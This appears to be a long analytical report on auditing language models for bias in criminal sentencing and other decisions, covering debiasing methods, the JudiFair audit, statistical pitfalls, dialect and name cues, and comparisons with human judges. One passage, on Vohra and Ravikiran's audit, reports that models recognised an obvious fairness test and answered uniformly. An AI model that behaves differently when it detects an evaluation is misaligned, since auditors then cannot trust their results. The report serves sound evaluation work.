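Tripathi and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA and LLaMA-2 on their questions about Indian criminal law. One set of training prompts stated each person's identity, such as religion or caste, but the correct answer never depended on it. The other set left the identity out and replaced the name with "X". They then tested the models trained on each set with prompts that included identities. Both kinds of training worked about equally well, raising the models' combined score for fairness and accuracy.

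The combined score was important for choosing when to stop training. Partway through, LLaMA became much less accurate while its fairness score rose, so a developer who monitored only fairness might have kept one of the worst versions. The researchers also regularly tested the models on ordinary English and stopped training when the models' predictions on it began to get worse.

The experiment shows that a model can learn to give consistent answers when its training examples are consistent. Fine-tuning on real judgments is harder because the model also learns from any unequal decisions they contain. The test questions were simple, covering 15 sections of the penal code and about 100 actions in a fixed template, whereas a bail application has pages of facts that can act as proxies. The models tested are also several generations old.

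Telling a model to ignore race or gender takes much less work than retraining it, but changes neither the model nor the information in the file. In Christian and Mazor's tests on everyday decisions, such instructions narrowed most gaps between groups but moved the answers further from those the models gave when race or gender was left out. The same effect in court could make decisions more equal between groups but less fair. Suppose a model recommends detention for 40% of group A and 50% of group B. If an instruction changes this to 70% and 72%, the demographic parity difference falls from 0.10 to 0.02, but the model recommends detention for 30 more people in every 100 from group A and 22 more from group B.

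A court that wants to use an instruction should run the same cases with the instruction, without it, and with the traits redacted. The redacted version shows what the model would recommend without that information. The court would need to repeat the test whenever the supplier updates the model, since an instruction that works on one version may not work on the next.

### Telling a real gain from a cosmetic one

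A debiasing method can hide which group a person belongs to and still make decisions less equal. Before turning to court cases, Brandl and colleagues tested models that predict a person's medical occupation from a short biography. They trained a separate classifier to guess the person's gender from each model's internal numbers.

| Training | Accuracy in guessing gender | Gap in macro-F1 between women and men |
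|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.2% | 2.0 points |
| Names and pronouns neutralised | 65.4% | 4.2 points |
| Overconfident predictions penalised | 96.0% | 1.0 point |

Of the three methods, neutralising names and pronouns was clearly the best at hiding gender but the worst on the task. A developer therefore has to measure the decisions the model will actually make, such as bail recommendations, and report each group's error rates as well as the gap between them.

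However, hiding gender can help a lot when the training data links it very strongly to the answer. In an artificial version of the same dataset, every nurse was a woman and every surgeon was a man. An ordinary model trained on it failed to identify any of the male nurses in the test set, but the model with neutralised names and pronouns scored 61.5 on them. The best method can therefore depend on how skewed the data is, and a result from one court may not apply to another.

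Repeated training runs are just as important, because chance alone can produce what looks like an improvement. In El Kacemi and colleagues' experiments, the penalty improved macro-F1 by 0.014 in the first run but lowered it in the other four. Their control with pairs such as "man" and "woman" changed the gender parity difference by +0.008, −0.023, +0.004, −0.004 and +0.008 across the five runs. A team that had done only the second run could have reported a reduction of about 15%.

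The five changes average −0.001. Their standard deviation is 0.013, so the standard error is 0.013/√5, or about 0.006. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval extends 2.78 standard errors on either side of the average, from about −0.018 to +0.015. This rules out the target reduction of 0.05 on these test cases, but not a small effect in either direction. The interval accounts only for the randomness of training. To account for the choice of test cases too, a developer would have to recalculate the gap on many random resamples of them.

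Five runs are too few to show whether a method has a small effect. Even if it has none, the gap will move in the same direction in all five runs one time in 16. A developer should therefore set the target and the number of runs in advance, and include a control that changes the training in a similar way without addressing bias, like the randomly paired words. A court that buys a finished model can ask the supplier for the results of every run, including any in which the gap grew.

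## Testing whether a model's decisions change with the defendant

A court that buys a finished model usually can't retrain it, but it can run a counterfactual audit, which changes only one detail of a case, such as the defendant's gender, and compares the model's decisions. Because the rest of the case stays the same, a gap between women and men can't be due to different charges. Several audits have found that models give different sentences when the defendant's identity changes. Other audits, which tested newer models outside law, have found almost no difference, and some of this disagreement may come from how researchers design the tests.

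### Building the test cases

JudiFair, the fairness test that Hu and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, follows the main steps on a large scale. The first step is to choose real cases, because invented ones tend to be short and a single detail has more influence in a short file. JudiFair uses 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments from the LEEC dataset. It varies 65 factors, such as the defendant's gender and wealth, the victim's religion, the judge's age and whether the court broadcast the trial online. The factors have 161 possible values in total, which gives 1,100 × 161 = 177,100 versions of the cases.

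The second step is to exclude cases where the law makes the factor relevant. Otherwise, a model that applied the law correctly would appear biased. Hu and colleagues left out bribery and other official misconduct when they varied the defendant's occupation, and defendants under 18 or over 75 when they varied age. The total of 177,100 seems to count the versions before these exclusions. Similarly, a tester who varies the victim's gender should exclude rape cases in China, where the law defines rape as a crime against women.

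The tester then changes one detail. In JudiFair, a sentence such as "Defendant is male" becomes "Defendant is female" or "Defendant is non-binary". This saves a lot of editing, but the rest of the judgment may still mention the defendant's wife or use the original pronoun. The researchers instructed the models to follow the inserted sentence if the two conflicted. A court testing a few hundred cases could instead change every pronoun and family term and have someone read the result.

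Next, the tester sends each version to the model in a separate conversation, because a model that received both together could notice the difference and make its answers match. Hu and colleagues told each model to act as a judge, explained China's limits on prison terms, and asked for only the verdict and the number of months. For the main test, they set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks words, to 0. At this setting the model should always choose the most likely word, but its answers can still vary slightly.

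Finally, the tester compares each version with the other versions of the same case. Skipping this step can give a misleading result. In one part of the hiring test in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), a change in the instructions seemed to lower the ratings of applicants with Black names by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. But Vohra and Ravikiran had attached the Black names to different applications in that part of the test. When they compared names on the same applications, the effect was −0.01.

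### Inconsistency, bias and unequal errors

JudiFair has three measures. Inconsistency is the share of judgments in which changing one factor makes the model's sentence longer or shorter. Bias is an average shift in one direction, such as longer sentences for women. "Imbalanced inaccuracy" compares the size of the model's errors, treating the court's actual sentence as correct.

At temperature 0, inconsistency ranged from 7.5% to 59% across 15 models, with a median of 17%. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often the models change their answers when the file stays the same. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a study of medical AI agents whose answers changed in 2.5% to 23.7% of repeated runs, depending on the model. If a model changes 17 of 100 sentences when the defendant's gender changes and 14 of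 100 when the tester repeats the same request, gender may account for only about three of the changes.

When a model's sentences are too long for both groups, imbalanced inaccuracy mostly repeats the bias result. Suppose a court sentenced a man to 24 months, and the model gives 60 months for his case and 63 when the defendant is changed to a woman. The errors are 36 and 39 months, so the model counts as less accurate for women only because its sentence for them is longer. This makes it unsurprising that Hu and colleagues found the two measures strongly related. The comparison is also artificial, because the court never decided the invented woman's case.

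### Measuring the gap in sentence length

To measure bias, Hu and colleagues used a regression with a separate starting level for each judgment. For gender, in simplified form, it is:

ln(months + 1) = level of this case + b × female + random error

The level absorbs everything that stays the same in the file, such as the crime and the evidence. Here "female" is 1 for the female version and 0 for the male one, and b measures the gap. With two versions of every case, b is simply the average difference between them on the logarithmic scale. An invented example with three cases shows the calculation:

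| Case | Male version | Female version | Difference in months | Difference in ln(months + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 12 | 13 | 1 | 0.074 |
| Fraud | 36 | 36 | 0 | 0.000 |
| Robbery | 120 | 126 | 6 | 0.048 |
| Average | 56.0 | 58.3 | 2.3 | 0.041 |

In an average measured in months, the robbery counts six times as much as the theft. The logarithm gives more weight to relative changes, so a few very long sentences don't dominate the result. Adding 1 to the months allows sentences of zero to be included, since zero has no logarithm. A coefficient of 0.05 means a sentence about 5% longer, or three extra months on a five-year term. The coefficient b is 0.041, and e^0.041 is 1.042, so the female versions received sentences about 4% longer.

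Life imprisonment and death sentences aren't measured in months, so the main regression leaves them out. If changing a defendant's ethnicity turned a 15-year term into a life sentence, the main result would miss the most serious kind of bias. The researchers repeated the analysis with life imprisonment counted as 400 months and immediate execution as 600, and found similar numbers of biased factors.

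### False alarms in 96 tests

Each of the 65 factors has one reference value, such as "male" for gender, which leaves 161 − 65 = 96 comparisons per model. If a model were completely fair and each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, about five comparisons (96 × 0.05 = 4.8) would still look significant. A report that a model was "biased on five factors" would therefore be very weak evidence that it was unfair.

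Hu and colleagues used the binomial test, as Wehnert and colleagues did for words in Swiss judgments, to calculate how often chance alone would produce at least as many significant results as they found. A fair model would have seven or more significant results about 20% of the time, and ten or more about 2% of the time. LFM 40B had a p-value of 0.205, which corresponds to seven significant results. The other 14 models tested at temperature 0 had far more than chance would produce. With a more lenient threshold of 0.1, the number of biased factors ranged from 12 of 65 for LFM 40B to 39 for Microsoft's Phi 4.

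The 96 comparisons reuse the same judgments, and several can share the same reference version, so they are not independent. This makes high counts somewhat more likely by chance than the test implies. The effect probably matters little for Phi 4, but it could matter for a model just above the threshold.

A real effect can also have causes other than prejudice. JudiFair varies the time of the crime between 9 a.m. and 3 p.m., and three models gave sentences 1.5% to 2.7% shorter for crimes in the afternoon. The models are presumably not prejudiced about the time of day, so they may just be sensitive to small changes in wording. Some gender effects were about as small. Phi 4, for example, gave women sentences 3% shorter. Neither prejudice nor sensitivity to wording should lengthen a defendant's sentence, but before attributing a gap to gender, a tester should check how much the model responds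 to details that carry no stereotype.

### Whether the models copied the courts

Hu and colleagues argue that the models' biases tend to mirror those of real courts. They write that when gender affected a model's sentences, women generally received shorter ones, as earlier research on human decisions had found. But in their detailed results, six models gave women significantly longer sentences, by about 4% to 11%, and no more than three gave them shorter ones.

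The same six models gave ethnic minority defendants sentences about 6% to 13% shorter than Han defendants. This overlap is odd because the two effects seem unrelated. One possible explanation is that the researchers mislabelled the versions, which someone with the raw answers could check. Until then, JudiFair is weak evidence about the direction of gender bias, although it does show that the models responded to gender.

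The evidence on *hukou*, or household registration, is also mixed. Two models gave significantly longer sentences to people from another province than to people registered locally, and two gave shorter ones, with differences of about 2% or less. The researchers compare this result with the longer sentences that Chinese courts have given rural migrants, but JudiFair does not compare rural with urban residents.

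Some other effects were more consistent. Most of the models that responded to the defendant's wealth gave shorter sentences to a person with no savings than to one with a million yuan. Many models gave longer sentences when a higher court heard the case or when the authorities had restricted the defendant's freedom before trial. These last two effects may not reflect prejudice. Higher courts usually handle more serious cases, so a model could treat the court's level as a sign that the crime was worse than the file suggests. This is still an error if the facts are the same, but better information about the crime might fix it.

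Some of the bias concerned traits that Chinese court records almost never mention. For example, Phi 4 and Llama 3.1 8B gave gay and bisexual defendants sentences about 4% to 5% longer than those they gave heterosexual defendants. The models are very unlikely to have learned this from Chinese judgments. The test may exaggerate the effect, because a real file would not normally include the sentence "Defendant is bisexual", and a model may give extra weight to an unusual statement.

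In the most extreme result, LFM 7B reduced its sentences by about 40% when the file described the presiding judge as having no savings instead of a million yuan. No court would put the judge's savings in a case file, so this result is better evidence of how unstable the model is than of what it would do in practice.

### Accuracy and bias

Hu and colleagues report that more accurate models were more biased, and suggest that models learn unequal treatment along with the courts' real sentencing patterns. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence depends heavily on one model:

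| Model | Average error against the court's sentence | Biased factors, out of 65 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-32B | 46 months | 22 |
| Phi 4 | 48 months | 39 |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 | 56 months | 30 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80 months | 25 |
| LFM 40B | 111 months | 12 |

Across all 15 models, those with smaller average errors tended to have more biased factors (correlation −0.70). Without LFM 40B, the correlation weakened to −0.42 and was no longer statistically significant. The most accurate model, DeepSeek R1-32B, had fewer biased factors than average.

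The number of biased factors a test detects also depends on how consistent the model's answers are. Gemini Flash 1.5 was fairly consistent, so even a 1.3% difference between a non-binary and a male prosecutor was statistically significant (p = 0.009). DeepSeek R1-32B changed its sentence in 55% of comparisons, and a 4.4% difference between poor and wealthy victims was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.091). LFM 40B was even less consistent. A model can therefore appear less biased because random changes in its answers hide its bias.

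The same problem affects the finding that a higher temperature reduced bias. At temperature 1, sentences changed in 28% to 84% of comparisons, and fewer factors were significant. A court should not raise the temperature to make a model fairer, because the bias may remain and defendants would receive more arbitrary sentences. It would be better to compare models by the average size of the effects, with confidence intervals, than by how many effects are statistically significant.

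### What an error of 219% means

The models' sentences differed from the courts' by an average of 65 months, and the average percentage error was 219%. The percentage error does not distinguish sentences that are too long from those that are too short, so it does not support Hu and colleagues' conclusion that the models were generally several times harsher than the courts.

Suppose a model gives sentences 10% shorter than the court's in nine cases out of ten. In the tenth, the court imposed two months and the model gives 44, an error of 2,100%. The average error is (9 × 10% + 2,100%) / 10 = 219%, although the model was more lenient than the court in nine of the ten cases. In the study, some of the models' sentences must have been much too long, because a sentence that is too short can't be wrong by more than 100%. The study would need to report the share of sentences longer than the court's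 to show whether most were too long.

The large errors also limit what the audit shows about practical use, because a court would have good reason to reject a model that is off by five years on average, whatever its bias. Most of the models were small or mid-sized, and all came out between January 2024 and January 2025. Hu and colleagues found that the newer and larger models were no fairer, but a comparison within a single year is weak evidence about models released since. The researchers also acknowledge that they did not systematically test more advanced prompts, such as asking a model to reason step by step or giving it relevant legal documents.

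### Smaller sentencing experiments

Other teams have tested invented cases, which makes it easier to control the details. Struniawski, Kozera and Konopka (2025), in *Bias or Justice?*, wrote Polish indictments for the theft of a smartphone from a shop. They asked three models for a verdict and varied the defendant's name and gender, birthplace or education. The paper's abstract reports significant gender bias, but none of the models gave significantly different prison terms to women and men:

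| Model | Women | Men | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 6.6 months | 8.9 months | 0.098 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.9 months | 6.0 months | 0.182 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.5 months | 5.0 months | 0.669 |

The only significant gender difference was in the length of Llama's suspended sentences, which averaged 20.9 months for women and 23.4 for men. Mixtral's gap in prison terms was not significant despite looking large, as its sentences for men accused of the same theft ranged from zero to 40 months. With so much random variation, a test with 50 to 100 indictments per group could easily miss a real difference of two months or show one that does not exist.

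The birthplace results are harder to trust. The figures for Mixtral are within 0.01 months of those for Llama and don't match Mixtral's own results in the gender test, so they may be a copying error. Gemma gave women born in the Middle East or Africa 2.4 months on average, compared with 4.5 for women born in Warsaw. Struniawski and colleagues suggest that their results reflect known inequalities in real sentencing, but the studies they cite found harsher, not more lenient, treatment of minorities.

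In the education test, defendants with a law degree received shorter sentences than those with a technical secondary education (5.3 months compared with 8.0). The test also changed the defendants' jobs and wages to match their education, so the gap could be due to any of the three.

The same team varied gender, the number of children and the value of the stolen item in *Analyzing LLM Sentencing Variability in Theft Indictments Across Gender, Family Status* (2025). They tested Llama 2 and Mixtral at temperature 0 and found significant differences, especially in the treatment of women with children. Their premise that none of the three factors should legally affect a sentence is doubtful, because Article 53 of the Polish Criminal Code requires courts to consider the extent of the harm and the offender's personal circumstances. A longer sentence for stealing something worth 10,000 złoty instead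 of 1,000 may therefore be correct, and caring for children may also be relevant. Auditors need a lawyer's advice on which differences the law allows before they run the model.

*Is Artificial Intelligence Fair for All?* (2026) compared 3,236 sentencing recommendations from six models and found that heterosexual defendants received longer sentences on average than LGBTQ defendants. The gap was mostly in cases where sexual orientation was prominent in the context, and it shrank but did not disappear when the prompt included general legal principles. In JudiFair, the gap was in the opposite direction for Phi 4 and Llama 3.1 8B. The two audits used different models, cases and countries' laws, so their results don't necessarily conflict, but neither supports a general claim about which group language models favour.

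None of the models' explanations in the 2026 study mentioned sexual orientation, so a judge could not have found the bias by reading them.

Most audits involve criminal sentencing, but the method can also be used in other areas of law. *Gender Bias in LLMs* (2026), for example, examines a shared-parenting scenario in Czech family law. Gender is harder to isolate there because words such as "mother" may imply who has looked after the child, so the file has to state each parent's role clearly.

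### Dialect as a sign of race

Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave language models short texts in African American English or standard American English and asked them to judge the speaker. In hypothetical trials, the models were more likely to convict speakers of African American English and to sentence them to death, even though the prompts did not mention race. This matters for courts because witness statements, police interviews and letters from defendants often preserve the way people speak, even after redaction.

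The experiment measured a tendency and didn't test how a model would decide a real case. The models were given a sample of the defendant's language but no evidence about the crime, so dialect could affect their answers far more than it would in a file with witness statements and forensic reports. A more realistic test would use a full case file and rewrite only the defendant's statement in a different dialect.

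Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested dialect again with newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Hofmann was one of the senior researchers. The models gave advice on health, salaries and legal problems instead of deciding trials, so the study is not a direct replication. In one legal question, a person who works more than 40 hours a week without overtime pay asks whether the employer is breaking the law, and the answer should not depend on who is asking.

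Dialect affected the advice, but not always to the disadvantage of Black users. With the open model OLMo 2 7B, the average result for questions in African American English was 8% lower than for the standard version on one of the three tasks, and 4% and 8% higher on the other two. This model never identified the writer as Black when the researchers asked it to guess. It may have responded to grammar or informality without connecting them to race, though the effect on people who speak the dialect would be the same. Adding a third version in informal standard English would help show whether informality explains the difference.

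### Names, labels and other cues

Tonneau and colleagues indicated a person's race through dialect, a first name, a direct statement such as "User is a Black male" or a record of an earlier conversation. They tested race and gender with 14.8 million prompts and compared the conclusions that each cue would support.

Different cues often gave opposite results. In eight of the nine combinations of three models and three kinds of advice, at least one cue showed an advantage for Black users and another showed a disadvantage, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. The same was true of gender. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, for example, some cues led to more favourable answers for Black users and others to less favourable ones. In 32% of cases, an audit that used only one cue would have reached a different conclusion about race than most cues supported.

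One reason is that models rarely infer race from some cues. GPT-5.2 correctly identified the race of Black users 99% of the time when it was stated directly, but only 9% to 36% of the time when the cue was a name, depending on the list of names. When the cue was an earlier conversation, it was correct less than 2% of the time. An audit that finds no difference between "Tyrone" and "Greg" may therefore show only that the model did not associate the names with race.

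A sentence that states the defendant's race is a strong cue, but models can easily detect it, and developers train them to respond carefully to such statements. It also poorly represents files in which race appears only through names, neighbourhoods or speech. A court should therefore test the cues that occur in its own files and report the result for each one, because an average could hide effects in opposite directions.

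### Audits that found no bias

The strongest reason to doubt that language models are biased in general comes from tests outside law. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models assessed job applicants, loan applicants and emergency patients whose files differed only in the name. They rated one file at a time, made a yes-or-no decision or ranked four people.

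The researchers planned 36 comparisons between groups before collecting the data, and none was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. The effect of a person's position in a list was at least as large as any effect of race that the researchers measured. The person listed first gained about 0.11 places in the ranking, perhaps only because of being listed first.

The researchers also checked whether the models could tell they were being tested. In the most obvious version, the model had to rank four files that were identical except for names from different racial groups. When later asked what the request was for, without any suggested answers, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They also ranked all four people equally every time, so the test gave no information about how they would treat real applicants.

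This does not prove that the models were hiding a preference, because they also gave equal rankings when the files differed only in a hobby, and equal rankings are correct for otherwise identical files. The researchers therefore built a disguised version in which the four people also had different qualifications. In that version, only 2% of the models' unprompted answers described it as a test of fairness, and there was still no significant racial gap.

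Young and Matthews reached a similar result in medicine. They tested 17 models in 24 configurations on descriptions of patients in pain, stating the patient's race and sex or suggesting them through a name. None of 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction. Differences in estimated pain severity were too small to matter, but the results for opioid decisions were less certain. The first part of the study could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points, so its finding of no significant difference does not show that the models treated patients equally.

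The choice of model and settings affected the responses much more than the patient's identity did. Depending on the configuration, the same white male patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses. A court's audit of one model therefore does not apply to another model, or even to the same model with different settings.

These results may be compatible with JudiFair's. Newer models could be fairer, and a name is a weaker cue than a statement such as "Defendant is from an ethnic minority". The tests also differ in how small an effect they can detect. In their least sensitive comparison, Vohra and Ravikiran could reliably detect only gaps of 0.22 standard deviations or more. If the logarithms of prison terms have a standard deviation of about 1, as they might in a mix of minor and serious crimes, a 5% longer sentence is a gap of about 0.05 standard deviations. Many of JudiFair's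 effects would be too small for such a test to detect reliably, although they would add months to a long sentence.

Neither study tested the newer models on criminal cases, while JudiFair and the Polish experiments used models that are now well behind the leading ones. A court can't conclude from these studies that a current model is biased or that it is fair.

### Planning an audit for a court

The number of cases that a court needs depends on the smallest gap it wants to find and on how much the model's answers vary. For a good chance (80%) of detecting a gap d at the usual 5% threshold, it needs about:

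n = (2.8 × s / d)²

Here s is the standard deviation of the differences between two versions of the same case, measured in logarithms. A court can estimate s from a trial run with 50 cases. If s is 0.30, finding a 5% gap takes (2.8 × 0.30 / 0.05)², or about 280 cases, and finding a 2% gap takes about 1,760. A court that tests several traits, cues or types of crime needs more cases, because it must use a stricter threshold to limit false alarms.

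The court should also include comparisons whose answer it already knows. It can run some files twice to see how much the model's decisions vary, and change a few details that should have no effect, such as the time of day. To check that the analysis can detect a real bias, it can copy the results, lengthen every sentence in one group by 5% and repeat the calculation. Vohra and Ravikiran did a similar check by adding an artificial gap of 0.50 places to their rankings, and their method estimated it at 0.48. When they added a gap of only 0.10, the estimate was 0.08, but it was too uncertain to rule out zero.

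## Comparing language models with human judges and jurors

An audit can show that a model gives women and men different sentences, but a court also needs to know whether its judges do any better. The strongest case for using models is that human judges are biased and inconsistent too. Earlier studies found that courts in the United States, China and Kenya treated people unequally. Irrelevant details can also influence sentencing, and *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) cites an experiment in which rigged dice had this effect. A model with a small bias could therefore fail a strict audit and still leave defendants better off, if it replaced judges with a larger bias.

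### What a fair comparison needs

To compare judges with a model, researchers must give both the same cases and vary the same details. They must then measure group bias separately from scatter, which is how much decisions on the same case file differ.

Many comparisons lack one of these elements. In October 2025, UNC School of Law held a mock trial with ChatGPT, Claude and Grok as the jurors. All three acquitted the defendant, a Black 17-year-old accused of robbery, whereas the judge in the real case on which the trial was based had convicted. This is weak evidence about racial bias, because neither the models nor the judge considered a version with a white defendant.

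Agreement with past decisions is also a poor measure of how well a model decides. *Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making* reports that three models agreed with human decisions in 56% to 68% of 150 cases and tended to favour rehabilitation. If the human decision-makers had refused parole in 60% of the cases, a program that always refused would have agreed with them 60% of the time.

Judges are harder to test than language models. A judge who sees two versions of a file will notice the difference, so each judge can usually decide only one. A model can decide every version hundreds of times. The estimates for judges are therefore much less precise.

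### Sympathy and precedent in a war crimes appeal

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), Spamann and Klöhn gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real international case. They varied the precedent and legally irrelevant facts about the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rate at which judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy but did not mention the defendants' characteristics.

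In *Judge AI*, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave the same case to OpenAI's GPT-4o and compared its decisions with those of the 31 judges. The model followed precedent and ignored how sympathetic the defendant seemed. The 91 law students in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024) did the same, whereas the judges did the opposite. Posner and Saran (2025) explain in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* that the model kept dismissing sympathy as legally irrelevant, even when they asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and when they told it to consider sympathy.

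Posner and Saran argue that experienced judges depart from rules when following them would produce a bad result, and that a model that decides like a student lacks this skill, so they do not conclude that the model is the better judge. But if judges sympathize more easily with defendants of their own ethnic group, this flexibility will produce group bias. The experiment can't show whether that happens, because it varied sympathy but not race or gender. A sympathetic portrait did not affect GPT-4o's decisions, but a defendant's ethnicity still might, as it did for several of the models in JudiFair.

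Posner offered an explanation for the model's behaviour in a 2026 lecture, reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* He said that models learn the "official story" of law from judicial opinions, which give formal reasons and leave out other motives. This is consistent with the judges not mentioning the defendants in their written reasons. A model fine-tuned on outcomes could still learn the effect of sympathy, because the outcomes would reflect it.

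The human baseline is also uncertain. With about 15 judges per defendant, a gap of 45 percentage points has a margin of error of about 30 points. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, later gave 61 federal judges a car accident case and found no evidence that sympathy mattered, and at best weak evidence that the law did. Models seem to do better than judges on technical questions. In the lecture, Posner described an experiment in which models and judges decided which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The models made no mistakes, while the judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong.

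### Closeness to the judges' average

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), a study in *Justice Quarterly*, compared the sentences that GPT, Gemini and Claude gave in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence, with those of 123 retired judges. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' did, and every model's sentences were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were.

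The first result is an advantage, since a sentence should not depend on which judge is available. The second is less impressive than it sounds. Suppose the judges' sentences average 60 months with a standard deviation of 24. The typical judge is then about 19 months from the average. A model that always gives 75 months is only 15 months away, so it is closer to the average than the typical judge even though its sentences are always harsher than the average.

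The study treats the average as a minimal standard and argues that a model that does better on it is closer to any plausible correct sentence. This doesn't follow, because if the correct sentence in the example were 45 months, the model would be off by 30 months and the judges by about 23 on average.

Closeness to the average reveals even less about fairness between groups. Suppose judges give men 14 months and women 10 for the same facts, and compare two models:

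| | Men | Women | Average distance from the judges' average for that group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual judges | 14 on average | 10 on average | 3 months | 4 months |
| Model A | 14 | 10 | 0 months | 4 months |
| Model B | 12 | 12 | 2 months | 0 months |

Model A has no error or scatter, and it keeps the whole gap between women and men. A court that chose the model closest to its judges would prefer Model A to Model B, which treats women and men alike. Model B could still be wrong, for example if ten months were the correct sentence for everyone. The *Justice Quarterly* abstract mentions no test that changed the offender's gender or ethnicity, so its results support the claim that models are more consistent than judges, but not the claim that they are less biased.

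### Mock jurors in a sexual assault case

Sun, Zappalà and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Jurors*, came closer to a full comparison by repeating an experiment that Fraser and colleagues had run with human mock jurors in 2023. They created 24 versions of the case by varying the defendant's race (Black or white) and social status (low or high), the number of allegations (one or five) and the delay before the report (5, 20 or 35 years). GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each judged every version 32 times, for a total of 2,304 responses.

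| | Human jurors | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of guilt, out of 100 | 58.82 | 63.56 |
| Guilty verdicts | 49% | 21% |
| Defendant's race | Harsher on white defendants | Harsher on white defendants |
| Five allegations instead of one | Raised guilt ratings | Raised guilt ratings |
| Longer delay before the report | Little effect | Lowered guilt ratings |

The models shared the jurors' racial bias, in a direction many people would not expect. They also rated guilt as more likely than the jurors did but convicted less than half as often, apparently because they required a higher probability before convicting. Testers should therefore compare bias in the ratings with bias in the verdicts, since a cutoff can widen or hide a gap in the ratings, as it did with bail recommendations.

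The effects of allegations and delay are harder to call bias. Repeated accusations may be relevant evidence, although many legal systems restrict their use, and a witness's memory may fade over 35 years. Sun and colleagues also tried to explain the racial effect by asking the models further questions, such as about stereotypes. The answers partly accounted for the effect, as did a measure of the "black sheep effect", people's tendency to punish offenders from their own group severely. But a model belongs to no racial group, and its answers to a questionnaire are only more output, so a correlation between those answers and the verdict doesn't show what caused the verdict.

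### Victims, employers and experts

Liu tested whether five models, including ChatGPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, share the human tendencies to see victims as more moral than other people and to let prestige influence unrelated judgments. The human figures come from earlier studies that used similar but not identical cases.

| What changed | Human benchmark | Models |
|---|---|---|
| A student becomes the victim of a minor harm | Moral rating rises 0.5 points | Rises 0.5 to 1.9 points |
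| The company that discriminated is prestigious | Compensation 3 times as high | About 1.6 to 3.1 times as high |
| The embezzler is a doctor, not a receptionist | 8 months longer | 3 months shorter to 13 months longer |
| The expert witness is from Ohio State, not Yale | Death sentence rating 1.5 points higher | 0.1 to 0.6 points higher |

On average, the models were more favourable to victims than people were and gave less weight to prestige. The average for the embezzlers is misleading, though, because some models favoured the doctor and others the receptionist. Across the four models that answered, the doctor's sentence was on average only about three months longer than the receptionist's, but the average gap in either direction was nearly five months. Some of the differences may also be lawful, since a doctor who steals from patients arguably commits a worse breach of trust.

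Liu also reports that no model rated a sexual assault victim as less moral for having consented to intimacy earlier, whereas people do. Only two models gave usable answers to both versions. Both gave the victim the maximum of 9 points each time, so a small penalty could not have shown up.

Each figure is an average of about ten answers, a small number given how much the answers varied. Gemini's compensation awards ranged from $20 million to $325 million. A model can therefore be less biased than people on average and still give answers that are too inconsistent for a court to use.

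### One model in every courtroom

A model that is less biased than the average judge would still repeat its bias in every case. Suppose the gap between men's and women's sentences averages four months across a country's judges, but some judges have no gap and others have one of eight months. Replacing these judges with a model that has a two-month gap would halve the average gap, but no defendant could then come before a judge who sentences men and women alike.

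Differences between judges also help the system correct mistakes. Suppose trial judges get 20 of every 100 bail decisions wrong, every case goes to appeal, and appeal judges overlook a fifth of the errors, so that four wrong decisions remain. If both courts follow the same model and it repeats its mistakes on appeal, all 20 remain. Judges have similar training and may have similar prejudices, so the figure for human courts would be somewhere between 4 and 20.

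Disagreement can also change the law. In *I'll Be the Judge of That!* (2025), Norton and Rapoport discuss Posner and Saran's experiment. Cynthia Norton, chief judge of a US bankruptcy court, describes following a binding precedent despite disliking the result, while urging the higher court to reconsider the precedent. If every court used the same model, fewer such objections might reach the higher courts.

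People also have to want to appeal. According to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, University College Dublin researchers found that explaining how an AI system works made people trust an unfavourable AI-assisted ruling more and reduced their intention to appeal. Fewer appeals save time if the ruling is right, but could leave a biased ruling unchallenged.

A single model is much easier to test and repair than a thousand judges. An audit of a few hundred cases can detect a 5% gap in its sentences, and one correction then applies everywhere the model is used. Few judges decide enough comparable cases to measure their individual bias. The model has this advantage only if someone runs the audits and has the power to withdraw it.

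### Better arguments and people without lawyers

A judge should listen to arguments without simply siding with the better advocate. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) measures how well models do this. The study used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the real judges had disagreed. Four models of varying skill wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side. Twenty judge set-ups (different models, or the same model with more or less reasoning) then decided the cases, with the advocates assigned to sides at random.

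If advocacy made no difference, each advocate would win half the time. Suttle and Lillis therefore define persuadability as the distance from 50%:

p = |wins of advocate 1 − wins of advocate 2| / (2 × number of trials)

An advocate that wins 75 of 100 trials against another scores (75 − 25) / 200 = 0.25, which is how far its win rate is above one half. On average, the stronger advocate in a pair won between 58% and about 70% of trials, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of its trials against the weakest.

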